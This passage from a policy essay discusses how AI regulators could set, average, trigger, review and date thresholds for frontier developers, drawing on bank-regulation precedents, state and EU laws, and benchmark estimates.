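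The scores for the world's most important banks create the same incentive. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019), a European Central Bank working paper, compared banks' year-end activities, which determine their scores, with their activities in other quarters. Systemically important banks cut back at year-end, and they cut back more where a lower score was worth more to them. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year for most of its indicators.

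Some AI indicators would be just as easy to manipulate. If a regulator recorded each company's compute access on 31 December, a developer that rents its chips could end one contract on 30 December and start the next on 2 January. A company could also postpone a release until after a yearly capability ranking. Training compute is harder to manipulate in this way, because a developer can't temporarily reduce the amount it has already used to train a model.

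### Averages and reports triggered by events

When a measure is averaged over a period, as the EU does with six months of user numbers, a one-day reduction barely changes the result. But the average lags behind a growing quantity. If the quantity doubles every 3.6 months, its six-month average is only about 59% of its current value, and its twelve-month average about 39%.

Averages suit quantities that go up and down, such as the number of users or rented chips. For capability, a regulator should use the highest recent score, because a company with a dangerous new model is no safer if its earlier model was weak.

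The states should count revenue over the latest twelve months instead of the last calendar year. If DeepSeek kept earning at its September rate, this rolling total would pass $500 million around the end of January 2027, eleven months sooner than under the present test. Companies would have to total their revenue every month, which any business of that size can do.

Regulators can also require a new report after a significant event. The state laws already do this for new frontier models and safety incidents. Illinois allows 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other sensible triggers would be a large new contract for chips, a merger, or an internal model that outperforms the company's most recently tested model by a set margin.

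These reports take little work until something happens, but then somebody has to read them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the responsible US agency and companies billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. They also warn of under-reporting, which has been a problem even where reports are compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. They suggest starting with a short, precise list of events and adding to it later.

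Triggers may also miss gradual change. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate over seven months, and there may have been no single day when the company had something to report. A trigger tied to public release would have missed Anthropic's three unreleased models.

### Moving the threshold

Many laws and bills already plan for their numbers to become outdated, but they differ in who can change them:

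| Law or bill | When someone must review or change the threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027 | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | At least every two years | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise it |
| EU AI Act | When necessary to keep up with the technology | The Commission, up or down |
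| EU Digital Services Act | When the EU's population changes by at least 5% | The Commission, by a fixed formula |

With sixfold efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold between two reviews under the FRONTIER Act. The official could not lower the threshold in response.

A formula is predictable and hard to lobby against. The population formula works because statisticians count people well, but AI has no comparably reliable measure. If a law cut its compute threshold each year in line with the central efficiency estimate, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. With the estimates at either end of the published range, it could stay at 10^26 or fall to 4 × 10^22, which is below the compute used for many harmless models. An error in the formula would also compound every year.

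Bommasani and colleagues recommend allowing an agency to use judgement and replace a bad indicator altogether, but companies then have to trust the agency. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law, on the two federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act gives officials strong powers to make rules, while Anthropic's draft gives them almost none. Bullock thinks this makes the draft weaker, but he sees a case for limiting powers that a president could use against a company he disliked.

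Supporters of open models have raised a similar fear. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early analysis that called the FRONTIER Act awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. The July text mostly addresses that objection by allowing an official only to raise the thresholds. Raising them can release developers from the scheme but cannot bring more in.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the dilemma behind all these choices, which is that a government may entrench a rule that doesn't work if it acts too early and may leave people exposed if it waits. The report treats which companies the law should cover as an open question. California's first recommendations are due within weeks, but the legislature may take much longer to act on them.

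### Expiry dates and continuous data

An assessment could carry an expiry date, after which it no longer counts. By default, it would be better to keep the company in its tier, or provisionally move it to a higher-risk one, until it supplies new evidence than to remove it from its tier. Otherwise, the company would benefit from delaying its next assessment. The regulator should make an exception if the regulator caused the delay.

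Short expiry dates require a lot of staff time. Reviewing five companies twice a year as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic would take about six person-years annually. Findings also age before a review is published. By the time METR published its assessment on 5 November, its earliest observations were almost three months old, and Anthropic had since finished training at least one new model.

A regulator could save effort by updating some evidence more often than the rest. It could rerun standard capability tests every quarter and after each major release, but fully inspect a company's security and management only once a year, or sooner if the tests or an incident gave it a reason.

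Continuous data would shorten the gap further. Cloud companies could report monthly on who rents large numbers of chips, and developers could send regular test results for their internal models. US supervisors already keep permanent teams at the largest banks. Anthropic's draft bill would go partway by requiring auditors to work with a company on an ongoing basis, which Bullock considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

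More data would also bring more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method for detecting acceleration on simulated results. When all developers began improving twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. The paper recommends investigating such signals further. A regulator watching many indicators for many companies would get many of them and would need staff to investigate them. A live feed of each laboratory's compute and test results would also be a prime target for spies and competitors, so the regulator would need strong security.

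### What to print beside a score

A dated ranking should let a reader judge whether each score still holds. Anthropic's entry from the August table of Epoch scores could look like this, with the expiry date as a suggestion:

| What to print | Example |
|---|---|
| Score and error range | 162.5 (90% range 159.3–165.8) |
| What the testers scored | Claude Fable 5, the company's best public model |
| What they left out | Unreleased models |
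| Date of the evidence | Models released by 2 August 2026 |
| Recent pace of change | Best scores rising by about 3.5 points a quarter |
| Threshold, and when someone last reviewed it | The value that applied on the date of the evidence |
| Expiry | 2 November 2026, or the company's next major release if sooner |

A tier assignment should carry the date of its evidence, because publication can come months later. This matters most for scores built from several sources, which may combine a September user count with a compute estimate from the previous December. For these scores, the entry should date each indicator, and the whole score should expire when its shortest-lived indicator does.

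An estimate's error range can matter more than its date. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) discusses METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current pace. Retesting the model every month on the same tasks would keep the estimate recent but would not make it much more certain.

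Expired entries should stay in the ranking, clearly marked as expired. If the regulator deleted them, a company that had refused a new assessment would look the same as one that nobody had ever flagged.
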